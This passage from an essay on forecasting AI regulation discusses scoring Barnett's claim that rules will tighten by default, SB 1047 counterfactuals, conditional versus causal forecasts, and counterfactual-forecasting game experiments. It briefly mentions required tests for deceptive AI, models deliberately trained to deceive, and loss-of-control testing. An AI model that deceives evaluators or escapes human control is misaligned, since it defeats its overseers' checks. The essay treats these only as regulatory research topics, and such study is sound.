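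To measure enforcement, a scorer could count investigations, published decisions and fines. This count lags years behind the others, because a regulator cannot punish a company until a duty applies and the company breaches it. The count can also be low either because companies obey the law or because everyone, including the regulator, ignores it. California's choices in implementing SB 53 may not change the number of laws, but *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) argues that they will affect AI governance well beyond the state.

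A forecaster who has one of these measures in mind should name it. If she means regulation in general, she should make a forecast for each measure and accept that some may turn out to be wrong.

### Did 2025 prove the pessimists right?

The reversals of 2025 proved wrong anyone who predicted in 2023 that Biden's order would still be in force two years later, and supported those who warned that it might not last. One reader told Barnett in November 2023 that the trend towards regulation might not continue smoothly and could even reverse. That reader deserves credit whatever happens next.

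They also count against Barnett's broader view, though less heavily. He expected rules to get stricter as AI became more capable, but federal rules became weaker even though AI improved a great deal between late 2023 and early 2025. His defenders can answer that he was describing a long-term trend and gave his precise forecast until 2035. That is a reasonable defense of the dated forecast, but a trend that allows for any number of reversals predicts very little. Barnett could make his view easier to test by saying how long federal rules could stay weak while AI kept improving before he would change his mind.

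Pessimists have to account for what happened in 2026. In Hobbhahn's scenario, people forget alarming AI accidents as they forget an oil spill. In October 2026, the White House demanded incident reports within days of learning about Anthropic's visa applications, none of which the State Department had processed. This looks more like the attentive government Barnett described, regardless of who deserves credit for that attention. But pessimists can fairly say that officials acted only after something had gone wrong, and imposed no penalties. In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organisations told Senate leaders that the companies' voluntary commitments would fall short without binding federal standards.

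A scorer can make the argument more precise by estimating how likely each event was under each view. Suppose optimists would have given the 2025 reversals a 40% chance and pessimists 70%. Someone who began with equal confidence in the two views should then have been about 64% confident in the pessimists' view. If optimists would have given the 2026 tightening a 70% chance and pessimists 40%, the same person should now be back at 50%. These numbers are invented, and few people on either side wrote down real ones in 2023. Anyone who supplies them now knows what happened and will be tempted to choose numbers that favour their own side.

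So the reversals only delayed the test of most of the broad claims. The next chance to check whether federal attention lasts comes on 20 January 2029, when a new president will take office and, unless Congress has passed a law by then, will be able to revoke Trump's orders on AI as easily as Trump revoked Biden's.

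## Unknown counterfactuals

Suppose Congress passes a law on frontier AI in 2028 and the next president leaves it in place. Barnett could say that regulation had arrived by default, as he predicted. An advocate who had spent five years lobbying for the law could say that it arrived because of the lobbying. They would agree about the text, the date and the votes, so a scorer could judge whether the forecast came true without resolving their disagreement. They disagree about a *counterfactual*, a claim about what would have happened had something gone differently, which nobody can check because history happened only once.

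Arguments about AI governance often depend on one of these counterfactual claims:

| Claim | Example | What nobody can observe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What would have happened without advocates | "The safety community produced the rules of 2023" | The same year with the same AI models but no safety community |
| What would have happened under a law that failed | "California's vetoed bill would have driven engineers away" | California with that bill in force |
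| What a law in force prevented | "SB 53 has stopped a disaster" | California without SB 53 |

Claims about advocates include cases where a warning prevents the predicted disaster, because the person who gave the warning has to argue that the disaster would otherwise have happened.

### Did regulation come by default?

Barnett's argument has five steps:

1. Governments did a lot about AI risk in 2023, when AI still had only a tiny effect on the economy.
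2. They acted mainly because language models had become impressive, and not because of a special push by people worried about AI catastrophe.
3. AI will become more capable, and public fear of losing control of it will grow.
4. Governments will therefore regulate more strictly, even without further effort from the AI safety community (the researchers, funders and campaigners who worry about such catastrophes).
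5. That community should therefore spend less effort on getting regulation and more on improving it, or on problems that others will neglect.

Some readers thought the measures of 2023 were too weak to be encouraging, but much of the argument was about why governments had acted. Barnett's main evidence was that the hearings, the summit and the executive order followed a run of striking new models. That timing can't separate his explanation from the alternative, because the same models also made people more willing to listen to advocates. The new models may also have alarmed officials, who then wrote advocates' ideas into the order. In that case, removing either the models or the advocates could have produced a very different order, and it would make no sense to ask which was the real cause.

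One critic replied that these policies did not "just happen" but took a huge amount of effort, much of it from the safety community, and that the situation would have been very different without that effort. Another thought that most of the recent wins depended on that community, and that it would need more advocates as its opponents lobbied harder. The effort was real, but the amount of work behind a campaign is poor evidence of what it changed.

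A third commenter proposed China as a test. Worries about AI catastrophe were less popular and less influential there, yet the government had already issued rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI. The generative AI rules required checks on training data, as well as red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The commenter thought Chinese officials might have borrowed this idea from Western safety researchers, but that testing was more likely just the common-sense way to stop an AI system from misbehaving. The European Commission had also proposed its AI Act before concern about AI catastrophe became widespread.

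The comparison is useful because it tests whether the effect appeared even where the supposed cause was weak. It supports the claim that governments would have passed *some* rules on AI without the safety community, but it is much weaker evidence about which rules. China's tests used a different definition of misbehaviour and did not focus on catastrophic risks. EU lawmakers added the duties on general-purpose models after the original proposal, when advocates were more active.

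The countries were not fully independent cases either. Another reader quoted a Chinese white paper from 2018 that called for regulating AI systems that may threaten humanity, and one from 2019 that raised concerns about self-improving algorithms. If Chinese officials already shared some of the safety community's concerns, China's policies can't be used to show what a government does without them. Officials in Beijing, Brussels and Washington can also read the same research, so advocates in one country may influence rules in another.

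The commenter who raised the comparison thought it only partly supported Barnett, because key parts of Biden's order seemed to reflect concern about catastrophe. Without that concern, the order would probably have looked more like the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, a non-binding document largely about discrimination, privacy and similar harms that the White House had published a year earlier. Comparing the order with the *Blueprint* avoids the differences between China and America, but the *Blueprint* came out before ChatGPT, and so before the models that Barnett thinks made the difference.

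Barnett and this commenter both ended up thinking that governments wanted to regulate AI anyway, and that the important question was whether they would do it well. The evidence from 2023 fits that position better than either extreme.

Another critic pointed out that Barnett's Manifold question was about what would actually happen, not what would happen without the safety community. Barnett answered that forecasting a world without the community's influence would have little value, because the community would almost certainly intervene. That is a good reason not to forecast a world with no advocates, but his advice that advocates move to other work depends on a different counterfactual, namely how much regulation would suffer if some of them did. The critics' claim about 2023 doesn't establish this, because even if the first hundred advocates mattered enormously, the next hundred could have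 mattered very little.

### A prediction about a vetoed bill

In August 2024 California's legislature was considering SB 1047, an AI safety bill much stronger than the later SB 53. It would have required developers of AI systems that cost more than $100 million to test them for catastrophic risks before deployment and be able to shut them down (McKay, *OpenAI Joins Opposition to California's AI Safety Bill*). On 21 August OpenAI sent a letter opposing the bill to its author, State Senator Scott Wiener. OpenAI predicted that the bill would threaten the growth of California's AI economy, slow innovation and lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says California's AI Safety Bill Will Hurt Innovation*, 2024). The legislature passed the bill, but the governor vetoed it (Astral Codex Ten, *SB 1047*, a blog post giving the supporters' side).

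OpenAI's prediction that SB 1047 would drive engineers out of California can't be scored, because the bill was vetoed. If engineers stay, OpenAI can say that the veto kept them there, and any who leave can't be leaving because of a bill that never took effect. SB 53 doesn't test the prediction either, because it requires only disclosure, and an engineer who tolerates that might still have left over SB 1047.

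Supporters of SB 1047 have the same freedom. They argued that the bill's safeguards were necessary to prevent harm such as cyberattacks and bioweapons. If someone uses AI in a major cyberattack, supporters can say that the bill would have stopped it, and critics can answer that the attacker would have used a model the bill didn't cover.

A law that does take effect leaves the opposite problem, because nobody can see the world without it. Say the yearly chance of an AI disaster in California is 2% without SB 53 and 1% with it, which would make the law a great success. One quiet year has a 99% chance if the law works this well and a 98% chance if it does nothing, so it provides almost no evidence. Even after fifty quiet years, the ratio would be

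0.99⁵⁰ / 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605 / 0.364 ≈ 1.7

Someone who initially thought the two views equally likely would then be only about 62% sure that the law had worked. A disaster in the first year would also be weak evidence, since it would be only twice as likely if the law did nothing as if it worked. Laws against common harms, such as fraud, are much easier to judge because there are enough cases to compare before and after the law took effect.

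### Conditional forecasts are not causal forecasts

People can avoid some of these arguments by forecasting before anyone knows whether a law will pass. For example, Manifold had a question on whether an AI would cause $500 million in damage by the end of 2026 if SB 1047 became law. The answer is a *conditional forecast*, a forecast of what will happen if some other event occurs. The difference between this forecast and one for a world without the law can be a completely wrong estimate of the law's effect, even if both forecasts are perfect.

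Suppose that AI is alarming in 300 of 1,000 possible worlds, meaning that it is dangerous and officials can see the danger. The other 700 worlds are calm. Legislators are much more likely to act in the alarming worlds.

| | Alarming worlds | Calm worlds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of worlds | 300 | 700 |
| Chance that the law passes | 80% | 10% |
| Chance of a serious incident without the law | 50% | 5% |
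| Chance of a serious incident with the law | 25% | 2.5% |

The law halves the risk in every world. It passes in 240 alarming worlds and 70 calm ones, so the chance of an incident in a world that has the law is

(240 × 0.25 + 70 × 0.025) / 310 ≈ 20%

It fails in 60 alarming worlds and 630 calm ones, so the chance of an incident in a world that lacks the law is

(60 × 0.5 + 630 × 0.05) / 690 ≈ 9%

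Incidents are more than twice as common in worlds with the law, even though the law reduces the risk in every world. Most worlds that pass the law were dangerous to begin with, just as people who take medicine are on average sicker than people who don't. A governor who saw prediction market odds of 20% with the law and 9% without it, and mistook the difference for the law's effect, would veto a law that halves the risk.

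The governor needs a *causal forecast*, of what would happen if somebody imposed the law on a world without regard to how alarming it was. With the law in all 1,000 worlds, the chance of an incident is

0.3 × 0.25 + 0.7 × 0.025 ≈ 9%

and with the law in none of them it is

0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.05 ≈ 19%

Statisticians write the conditional probability as P(incident | law) and the causal one as P(incident | do(law)), where "do" means someone intervenes to bring about the law.

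The Brier score can't correct the mistake, because it rewards the conditional probability. If the law passes, an incident follows about 20% of the time, so a forecast of 20% gets the best expected score. A forecaster who correctly answers the governor's question with the causal figure of 9% has an expected penalty about 0.011 higher.

Forecasters can get closer to the causal answer by forecasting separately for each kind of world. In the alarming worlds, the conditional forecasts are 25% with the law and 50% without it, and the difference is the law's true effect. Nobody knows which kind of world they are in, but a question writer can split the question by a visible sign, such as whether an AI incident caused more than $100 million in damage before the vote. This removes only the part of the error that the sign captures. Choosing by lottery which states adopt a law would remove nearly all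 of the error, but legislatures don't assign laws randomly.

Claims about advocates are open to the same mistake. If advocates prefer to work with governments that are already worried about AI, governments with many advocates will pass stricter rules even if the lobbying achieves nothing. If advocates instead choose governments with hostile officials, successful lobbying could look useless.

### "I was almost right"

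When the facts can't settle a counterfactual, people tend to choose the version that suits them. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Prof Tetlock on why accurate forecasting matters for everything*, Philip Tetlock gives the example of President Reagan and the end of the Cold War. Conservatives were sure that without Reagan the Cold War would have continued and might have got much worse. Liberals were sure that the Soviet economy was collapsing anyway and that Reagan had wasted hundreds of billions of dollars on defence. Tetlock compares this to running a medical trial and making up the results for the control group.

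Tetlock had tested the habit in two studies of professional observers of world politics, which he published in 1998 as *Close-Call Counterfactuals and Belief-System Defenses*. A close-call counterfactual is a claim that history nearly took another course. In the first study, which dealt with past events, he measured which general theories of world politics the experts accepted and how strongly they preferred simple explanations and firm conclusions. He then asked them to judge stories in which a small change sends history in another direction. Experts tended to reject these stories when they threatened a favourite theory, a defence Tetlock called "I was not almost wrong". For example, someone who believes that nuclear deterrence reliably keeps the peace has a reason to deny that the superpowers ever came close to nuclear war.

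The second study examined experts' own conditional forecasts after the outcomes were known. Experts whose forecasts had failed now tended to accept close-call stories (the "I was almost right" defence), because a story in which the predicted event nearly happened protected the reasoning behind the forecast. For instance, experts who had expected the Soviet Communist Party to keep power could say that the hardliners' coup of August 1991 had almost succeeded. In both studies, the experts with the strongest preference for simplicity and firm conclusions used these defences most.

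The studies are more convincing together than either would be alone, because they show people accepting close calls when they have been wrong and rejecting them when they have been right. An expert who accepts that the coup nearly succeeded may be right, and one who doubts most close calls may just think that large forces drive history, but neither view explains this pattern. Tetlock and colleagues report that Tetlock's later, much larger study of expert predictions also found self-serving counterfactual reasoning.

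Optimists and pessimists about AI governance could both defend a wrong prediction by saying that events nearly went the other way. An optimist can say that federal regulation would have lasted if a few swing states had voted differently in 2024. A pessimist can say that governments paid attention in 2023 only because one chatbot happened to become popular. Either statement could be true. A scorer can check for bias by asking each person about close calls that would help their record and others that would weaken it.

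### Rerunning history in a game

Psychologists can test counterfactual forecasts in a computer game because, unlike the Cold War, it can be rerun. IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence community, started a programme to do this. IARPA's *Proposers Day Notification for Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)* (2017) gives the reason for the programme. After a failure, organisations usually work out what would have prevented it and draw a lesson from the answer, but hardly anyone had measured whether such answers were accurate. The notice lists Paul Lehner, who helped devise the method of inferred probabilities, as the contact. IARPA later reported that hundreds of people had made predictions about complex simulations for the programme.

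Quartz's *How individuals and companies can get better at making decisions* describes the first round. One of the four simulations was Civilization V, a strategy game in which empires explore, trade and fight. The computer played against itself, and forecasters received a long report on one complete 500-turn game. In one game, the Inca had become by far the strongest power, and forecasters had to estimate what would have happened if the river around the Inca capital had dried up at the start. The researchers knew the answer because they could change the river and rerun the game many times.

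Four teams competed. Students training as intelligence analysts were the control group, and two research companies, Raytheon BBN and Charles River Analytics, each entered a team. The fourth team used "superforecasters", people who had scored in the top 2% in earlier tournaments about world events. Over a year, 30 of them answered 100 questions about the four simulations.

The superforecasters scored highest, 0.6 standard deviations above the control group. Raytheon BBN's team scored 0.37 above it, and Charles River's was about level with it. Raytheon had recruited members of the public and given them a structured process that alternated private work with discussion, but it had also screened them with intelligence and personality tests. The results therefore show that some teams were better than others at counterfactuals, but not how much of the difference came from the method and how much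 from the people. They also only compare teams with one another, so they don't show how close even the best team came to the truth.

The winners' approach included first checking how often things usually happen. Ezra Karger, one of the superforecasters, used 50 practice games with six players each, which gave him 300 examples of how a civilisation's population develops, before he considered the river. Tetlock told 80,000 Hours that some people who knew a great deal about the game made poor forecasts. Quartz reported that epidemiologists who made their own predictions in a simulated epidemic also did badly, although the superforecasters had found their advice useful.

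A later experiment casts some doubt on choosing judges of counterfactuals by their record. In *A Crowd of 'Crowds Within'*, Widmer, Summerville and colleagues (2021) had teams of three spend 12 hours analysing a simulated game and answer 18 questions about what would have happened in three altered versions of it. They then compared ways of combining the members' answers. Giving more weight to members who were accurate about the game's factual outcomes produced slightly more error than a plain average. Using both the early and the final forecasts of every member worked best. The differences were all tiny, with none larger than 0.007, so the result is a reason for caution and not proof that records are useless. The superforecasters were themselves selected for their record of forecasting real events.

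Karger later helped build a similar test for AI systems, *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026), which uses Freeciv, a game modelled on the Civilization series. A language model reads a report on the game at turn 60 and forecasts events between turns 90 and 270. To test causal forecasts, the researchers copy the saved game, change one thing and let the copy continue. They can then score a forecast of P(Y | do(X)) against what happens in the changed copy.

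The researchers tried two changes, switching a civilisation's government to a republic and giving it 500 extra gold. Each model forecast the outcome with and without being told about the change, and the researchers compared both forecasts with the changed game. All nine models did better on average when told about the change, by 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and by 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold.

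Lee and colleagues also tested whether the word "if" alone could alter a forecast. The Brier score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was 0.165 with an empty condition, close to the 0.169 it scored without one. With the real condition about the republic, it rose to 0.360. The researchers take this as evidence that the model responded to the change and not just to the wording. But 0.360 is worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 50% every time, so the test doesn't show that the model responded well. The researchers describe these tests as demonstrations, not a full benchmark.

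In FOCUS, forecasters see how history turned out and estimate how it would have differed, like someone asking what 2023 would have been without advocates. In ForecastBench-Sim, they predict a future that is still hidden, like a legislator deciding whether to pass a bill. Luck also matters more in ForecastBench-Sim, which scores a forecast against a single continuation, where one lucky battle could change the result. The FOCUS researchers averaged many runs, and Lee and colleagues suggest running each world many times in future.

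### Why the games don't settle politics

Tetlock argues that Civilization V resembles politics because causes interact and feed back on one another, some choices can't be undone, and chance plays a part. He said that whether success in the game leads to better judgement about the real world is "a complicated question". The psychologist Don Moore, who worked with Tetlock on an earlier project, told Quartz that he doubted the skill would transfer, because in his research people who overcame overconfidence in one area often stayed overconfident in others.

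The games leave out much of what makes counterfactuals about AI policy hard. Karger had 300 examples, but there has been only one Biden order and one SB 1047. The researchers could change a river in the game and leave everything else as it was, but nobody can remove only the safety community from 2023, because its members also founded companies, trained researchers and advised officials. Without them, the AI models might have been different too. Freeciv's computer players follow fixed rules, while real companies hire lobbyists, and politicians read forecasts and change their plans.

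Motive may matter even more. Tetlock's 1998 studies found the bias in experts who were protecting theories they cared about. FOCUS participants were answering questions about a game, so they had no such theories to protect. A good score in FOCUS shows that a person can reason well about a counterfactual when the answer doesn't threaten them, but it provides little evidence about how the same person would judge whether their own lobbying had worked.

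### Voided conditions

A scorer should void a conditional forecast when its condition fails, recording it as neither right nor wrong. For example, the creator of a Manifold question about how many organisations would have models subject to SB 1047 in 2029 wrote in advance that a veto would void the question, and it resolved as "N/A" after the veto. OpenAI's prediction about engineers leaving should also be voided.

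The forecaster has to define the condition as carefully as the outcome. In an online argument about SB 1047, one critic predicted that if the bill passed in its current form and no court or later amendment changed it, a new state body would advise companies to restrict what their models say about topics such as misinformation. The condition was exact, which matters because legislators often amend bills. But another reader objected that non-binding advice was a much weaker outcome than a judge holding a company liable.

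Scorers should also publish the number of voided forecasts. Otherwise someone could make dozens of frightening predictions about bills that have no chance of passing without risking a bad score.

Manifold's *Will SB 1047 become law?* used an alternative to voiding. Forecasters gave a probability for each of the four combinations of whether the bill would become law and whether Meta would openly release Llama 4, its next major model. The conditional forecasts can be calculated from these four numbers, but a Brier score over them can reward or penalize a forecast whose condition never occurred. In the invented example below, two forecasters agree about everything except what Meta would do if the bill became law.

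| Combination | First forecaster | Second forecaster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Law, open release | 10% | 18% |
| Law, no open release | 10% | 2% |
| No law, open release | 60% | 60% |
| No law, no open release | 20% | 20% |

If the bill fails and Meta releases the model, the squared errors total 0.220 for the first forecaster and 0.233 for the second. The first gets the better score, although the outcome is no evidence of who was right. A scorer can avoid this by scoring the forecast about the bill separately, then scoring only the conditional forecast whose condition came true.

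### Naming the traces in advance

Voiding doesn't help with claims about advocates or about laws already in force, because their conditions concern a past that can't change. For these claims, both sides can agree in advance on the traces that each cause would leave. BetterEvaluation, a site about methods for judging programmes, lists this method, under the name "modus operandi", among the ways to check whether an intervention contributed to a result. The name comes from the detective's idea that a culprit leaves a characteristic pattern. The site also lists asking informed people what they think caused the result.

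Barnett and his critics could have agreed on a list like this for the next major AI rule:

| Evidence that advocates mattered | Evidence that the rule was coming anyway |
| --- | --- |
| The final text adopts unusual provisions that advocates proposed first | Officials' drafts contained those provisions before advocates proposed them |
| Officials with no ties to advocates say that they relied on their work | Those officials say that a new model or an incident prompted them |
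| Governments that advocates ignored pass rules without those provisions | Governments that advocates ignored pass similar rules at about the same time |

Each side should also give a probability of finding each trace before looking. If the critics give an 80% probability to finding unusual provisions from advocates and Barnett gives 40%, finding them favours the critics by two to one. Traces can show that advocates contributed, but they are weaker evidence that the rule would not exist without the advocates, because another group might have proposed the same provisions a month later.

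A law that has taken effect can also leave evidence of what it changed. If a developer runs a safety test only because a statute requires it, finds a serious flaw and delays the model, the developer's records show one way the law reduced risk. Someone would still have to judge whether the flaw would have led to a disaster.

Manifold's *Will any large company leave California because of AI regulations?* gave examples in advance of what it would accept as evidence that regulation caused a move. A post by Jeff Bezos mentioning that a company was moving its training to Virginia because of SB 1047 would count. The conspiracy theorist Alex Jones's interpretation might not. This is much better than counting every company that leaves, since companies also move for lower taxes or cheaper housing. But it depends on what people say about motives, and a company that dislikes a law has a reason to blame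 it.

For a law like SB 1047, a scorer could also look for evidence that is harder to fake. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, so if such a law drove companies out, developers above that threshold should leave more often than similar developers just below it.

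## Rewriting a claim as questions that events can settle

"Regulation will get stricter" doesn't describe a single event, but it makes some events more likely. If the claim is right, Congress has a better chance of passing a law on frontier AI, and regulators have a better chance of fining somebody under it. A scorer can therefore replace the claim with several *indicator questions*, dated and resolvable questions whose answers are evidence for or against it. The procedure has seven steps:

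1. Quote the claim together with the paragraph around it.
2. List the readings that a fair-minded person could give it.
3. Ask the author which reading is right or, failing that, ask someone who agrees with the claim.
4. Write several questions on which the claim and a stated rival give different odds.
5. Give each question a deadline, a resolution source and a fallback.
6. Have each side write down how likely it thinks each answer is.
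7. Have both sides accept the list in public before anyone knows the outcomes.

A sympathetic reader is a better stand-in for the author than a critic, who will be tempted to choose the interpretation that is easiest to refute.

### What Barnett meant

Barnett expected regulations to "get stricter and become wider in scope" as AI becomes more capable. In the same paragraph, Barnett compared AI with earlier technologies, predicted that public fear of losing control would grow at the same time, and conceded that regulations would sometimes fail.

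"Stricter" could mean that the rules require more of companies or that regulators punish more breaches. "Wider in scope" could mean that the rules cover more companies, more kinds of risk or more countries. The claim could also describe a long-term trend or mean that every jump in capability brings new rules.

Barnett told critics that he meant the general trajectory, but he didn't say which kind of strictness or scope he had in mind, so the questions should cover several kinds. Questions about real events can't test his view that all this would happen without further effort from the AI safety community, and the scorer should say so.

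The claim also needs a rival, because an event supports a claim only if it was less likely under some alternative. A pessimist might write: "Governments will react to alarming incidents but will mostly rely on voluntary promises, and binding federal rules will stall or won't last."

Finally, Barnett's claim applies only if AI keeps improving, so the two sides should choose a measure of capability now and void all the questions if that measure hasn't risen by the last deadline.

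### Five questions

In the questions below, a *safety duty* is a legal requirement meant to prevent severe harm from a general-purpose AI model. The requirement must apply because of the model's general capability, its training cost or the computing power used to train it. Rules on privacy, copyright and government purchasing don't count. Much of this definition comes from the 2026 question on Manifold about a federal safety law, which counts a requirement only if it depends on general capability and not on a particular use or audience.

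1. Passage: between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2028, will a federal bill that imposes a safety duty on private developers become law? A duty to disclose safety tests is enough. The bill counts if the president signs it, if Congress overrides a veto, or if it becomes law without a signature. Executive orders, state laws, research funding and study commissions don't count. The source is Congress.gov.
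2. Force: on 31 December 2029, will a federal statute, regulation or executive order require developers to meet a government safety standard, or to get approval, before they release a model that is subject to a safety duty? Developers must already have to comply on that date. Voluntary schemes, disclosure duties and state laws don't count, and neither does a rule that a court has suspended. The sources are the US Code and the Federal Register.
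3. Risks covered: on 31 December 2029, will a federal safety duty in force require developers to test whether a model could escape human control? The legal text must describe that risk, though it can use other words. A duty to test for "catastrophic risk" counts only if the law's definition includes loss of control. The sources are the same as for the force question.
4. Enforcement: between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2029, will the federal government, California or New York fine a developer, or make it withdraw a model, for breaching a safety duty? A settlement in which the developer pays counts, but an unfinished lawsuit doesn't. A later appeal doesn't change the answer. The sources are court records and the announcements of the responsible federal agency and the two states' attorneys general.
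5. Britain: between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2029, will an Act of Parliament that imposes a safety duty receive Royal Assent, the monarch's formal approval? The duty need not have started. The source is legislation.gov.uk.

The questions of whether a law has passed and whether it is in force can have different answers. If Congress passed a law in December 2028 with the SAFE AI Act's 18-month delay before taking effect, the answers would be yes on passage and probably no on force.

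The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates or authorizes* is a good model for the passage question. It covered the period up to the end of 2025 and lists what a bill must contain and what is not sufficient, such as money for research or a definition of AI. The final crowd forecast was 1%, and no such law passed. The criteria have a small gap. They require a signature or an overridden veto, but under the US Constitution a bill can also become law if the president leaves it unsigned for ten days, not counting Sundays, while Congress is in session. The criteria handle terminology better. A qualifying law must mention AI but can use any clearly identifiable term for it, so a law about "super intelligence", the Trump administration's new name for AI, would count.

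The enforcement question covers only three governments because someone must be able to confirm a "no" answer, and a small fine in one of fifty states would be easy to miss. Bosse and colleagues had the same problem with events too obscure to make the news. One of their questions was whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to a sanctions list. The AI models that resolved it got it wrong because they found no reports of additions and never searched the list itself.

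Before accepting the criteria, both sides should try them on past events. Biden's order required developers to report, so it would not have counted for the force question even while it was in effect. The voluntary vetting of June 2026 would not count for any of the federal questions. If Barnett thinks either measure should have counted, he should say so before the questions open. Traders on Manifold's *Will the US government require AI labs to run safety/alignment evals* discovered such a problem too late. One argued for a yes because Biden's order made developers report the results of certain safety tests, but a duty to report results isn't clearly a duty to run the tests.

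### Renamed agencies, lost pages and repealed laws

An agency's name can change within three years, as the US AI Safety Institute's did in 2025. The criteria should therefore say that if another body takes over an agency's work, the question applies to that body. Manifold's *Will the United States ban AI research by the end of 2037?* applies the same rule to the country, so a very similar country that replaced the United States under a different name would count.

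Defining models by comparison with a product is also risky. Manifold's *Will the US enact AI regulation for all Mythos+ models in 2026?* covers models with hacking or biological capabilities similar to those of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The comparison works for a question that lasts six months, but by 2029 few people may remember exactly what the model could do.

Web pages change too, so the scorer should save copies of the sources when the questions open and again at each deadline. One of Bosse and colleagues' questions was whether the US Department of Transportation would list certain grants on its website between October and December 2025. Google's Gemini 3 Pro looked at the page in January, saw that its last update fell within that period, and answered without checking further. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes found copies from the right months in the Wayback Machine, an archive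 of old web pages. If an official site disappears, the scorer can use the official printed text.

Each question also has to specify whether state laws count and what happens if a federal law overrides them. The enforcement question counts fines under state or federal law, so it would still be meaningful after an override. A separate question on overriding state laws could borrow from Manifold's *Will a federal moratorium on ~all state level AI regulation*, which counts an indirect ban, in which most states would have to give up regulating AI to receive more than $10 billion in federal funding.

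If Congress repeals a law, the passage question stays at yes, but the force question depends on what is in force on the chosen day. Manifold's *When will a national law be in force in the US* counts an executive order only if it survives the first 100 days after the opposing party takes the White House. Biden's order would have failed, since Trump revoked it on his first day. This rule is a sensible test of whether an order lasts, but it can leave a question open for many years if one party keeps winning. The force question uses a date more than eleven months after the January 2029 inauguration, so it will have an answer on time whoever wins.

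The deadline greatly affects the odds. Metaculus' *Will the U.S. have passed legislation that requires cybersecurity around AI models* (2023) had a forecast of 10% for a law before 2026, and the same question with a deadline of 2030 had 85%.

### How far each answer should move belief

Each side now estimates the chance of a yes to each question. Dividing the probability of the actual answer under the claim by its probability under the rival gives a *likelihood ratio*. A ratio of 2 means that the answer was twice as likely if the claim is right. The scorer multiplies the starting odds by the ratios:

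final odds = starting odds × ratio₁ × ratio₂ × …

This simple version is valid only if the questions are independent under each view. The probabilities and answers in the table below are invented. The last two columns show what changes when each side accounts for the answers in the rows above.

| Question | Answer | Chance of yes: claim, rival | Ratio | Chance of yes given the answers above: claim, rival | Ratio |
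| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Passage | yes | 80%, 40% | 2.0 | 80%, 40% | 2.0 |
| Force | yes | 60%, 20% | 3.0 | 70%, 45% | 1.6 |
| Risks covered | yes | 45%, 15% | 3.0 | 70%, 60% | 1.2 |
| Enforcement | no | 50%, 25% | 0.67 | 55%, 40% | 0.75 |
| Britain | no | 60%, 40% | 0.67 | 65%, 50% | 0.70 |
| All five | | | 8.0 | | 1.9 |

When the answer is no, the ratio is calculated from the chances of a no, so the enforcement question gives 50% / 75% = 0.67. If the questions were independent, someone who began with equal confidence in the two views would end up 89% confident in Barnett's claim. With the corrected ratios, they would end up 66% confident.

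The difference arises because a single law could produce all three yes answers. Once Congress has passed a safety law, even a pessimist will think it fairly likely that federal rules are in force a year later, so a yes on that question is weaker evidence for Barnett. If the law's passage had guaranteed the yes answers about rules being in force and about risks, the three answers together would have a ratio of 2, while treating them as independent gives 18.

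A complete correction needs a probability for every combination of answers, and five yes-or-no questions have 32 combinations. It's easier to group the questions that one law could settle, which here are whether it passes, whether it has legal force and whether it covers the specified risks. Each side can estimate the chance of zero, one, two or three yes answers in that group. The scorer can then treat the group as one piece of evidence.

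Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend choosing indicators that are strongly correlated with the long-term outcome but weakly correlated with one another. That is why there is a question about Britain, although one alarming accident could push both governments to act. They also advise against choosing events that almost certainly won't happen. A Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo would greatly raise the risk of human extinction, but it is so unlikely that asking about it would teach forecasters almost nothing. For the same reason, "Congress will ban the training of frontier models in 2027" would be a poor test of Barnett's claim.

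Each side should supply the probabilities for its own view. If a pessimist filled in Barnett's column, she could put 99% on every question, and a single no would then ruin his score. It also helps if each side says in advance what would change its mind. In May, an automated trader on Manifold's 2026 question, whose estimate was then 45%, wrote that the estimate should fall back towards 25% if, by September, the White House had dropped its plan to vet new models and not replaced it.

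### Barnett's own question

Barnett turned his forecast about deception rules before 2035 into a Manifold question whose criteria build on the methods listed in his essay. Manifold's *Will the US regulate AI development by end of 2025?* listed the question at 82% in February 2026, within his range of 60–90%.

A similar Metaculus question with the same deadline, *Will global-catastrophic-risk-focused evaluation of certain AI systems by accredited bodies become mandatory*, had much lower odds, at 45%. It requires accredited evaluators and a focus on global catastrophes, which probably explains some of the gap. The two sites also have different forecasters, which may explain some of it too.

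A bigger problem than the wording of Barnett's question is that people who disagree with him can expect the same answer. One critic bet on yes but thought that catching and fixing deceptive AI would probably remain mostly unsolved in 2035. Another reader doubted that anyone had the tools for tests that would catch the most dangerous kinds of deception. Both could accept that governments will require *some* test. If Barnett and his critics all give a yes about 80%, the likelihood ratio of a yes is close to 1, and even a clear answer in 2035 will do little to show who is right.

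Barnett and his critics disagree about whether the required tests will work. A question that events could settle is whether, before 2035, an independent team will report that tests required by US law caught at least 80% of models that researchers had deliberately trained to deceive. Barnett might well give that a higher probability than his critics would.

### The proxies he rejected

The critic who bet on yes had also proposed the rough forecasts that Barnett turned down, all of which were conditional on transformative AI not arriving first. One was the forecast about Americans' most important issue in 2028, and another was about the future opinion of the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger. Barnett said that he would first have to learn how Hubinger thinks, and that he wasn't sure what disagreement a third forecast was meant to capture.

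He was right that public opinion is a poor measure of how strict rules are. Governments regulate aircraft closely, though hardly any voters consider aviation the most important issue. But he had also predicted that stricter rules would coincide with growing public fear of losing control of AI, which a poll could test. The poll should ask people directly whether they fear losing control, because someone can be frightened of AI and still care more about the cost of living. The two sides could add it as a sixth question, as long as they use it only to test the prediction about fear.

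### Asking about Anthropic's trust

Another forecaster wanted to ask whether AI companies would break their safety commitments, but found many of them too vague. Google DeepMind's policy described measures that the company "may" apply. Anthropic promised security that would make it "unlikely" for certain attackers to steal its models, but did not define "unlikely".

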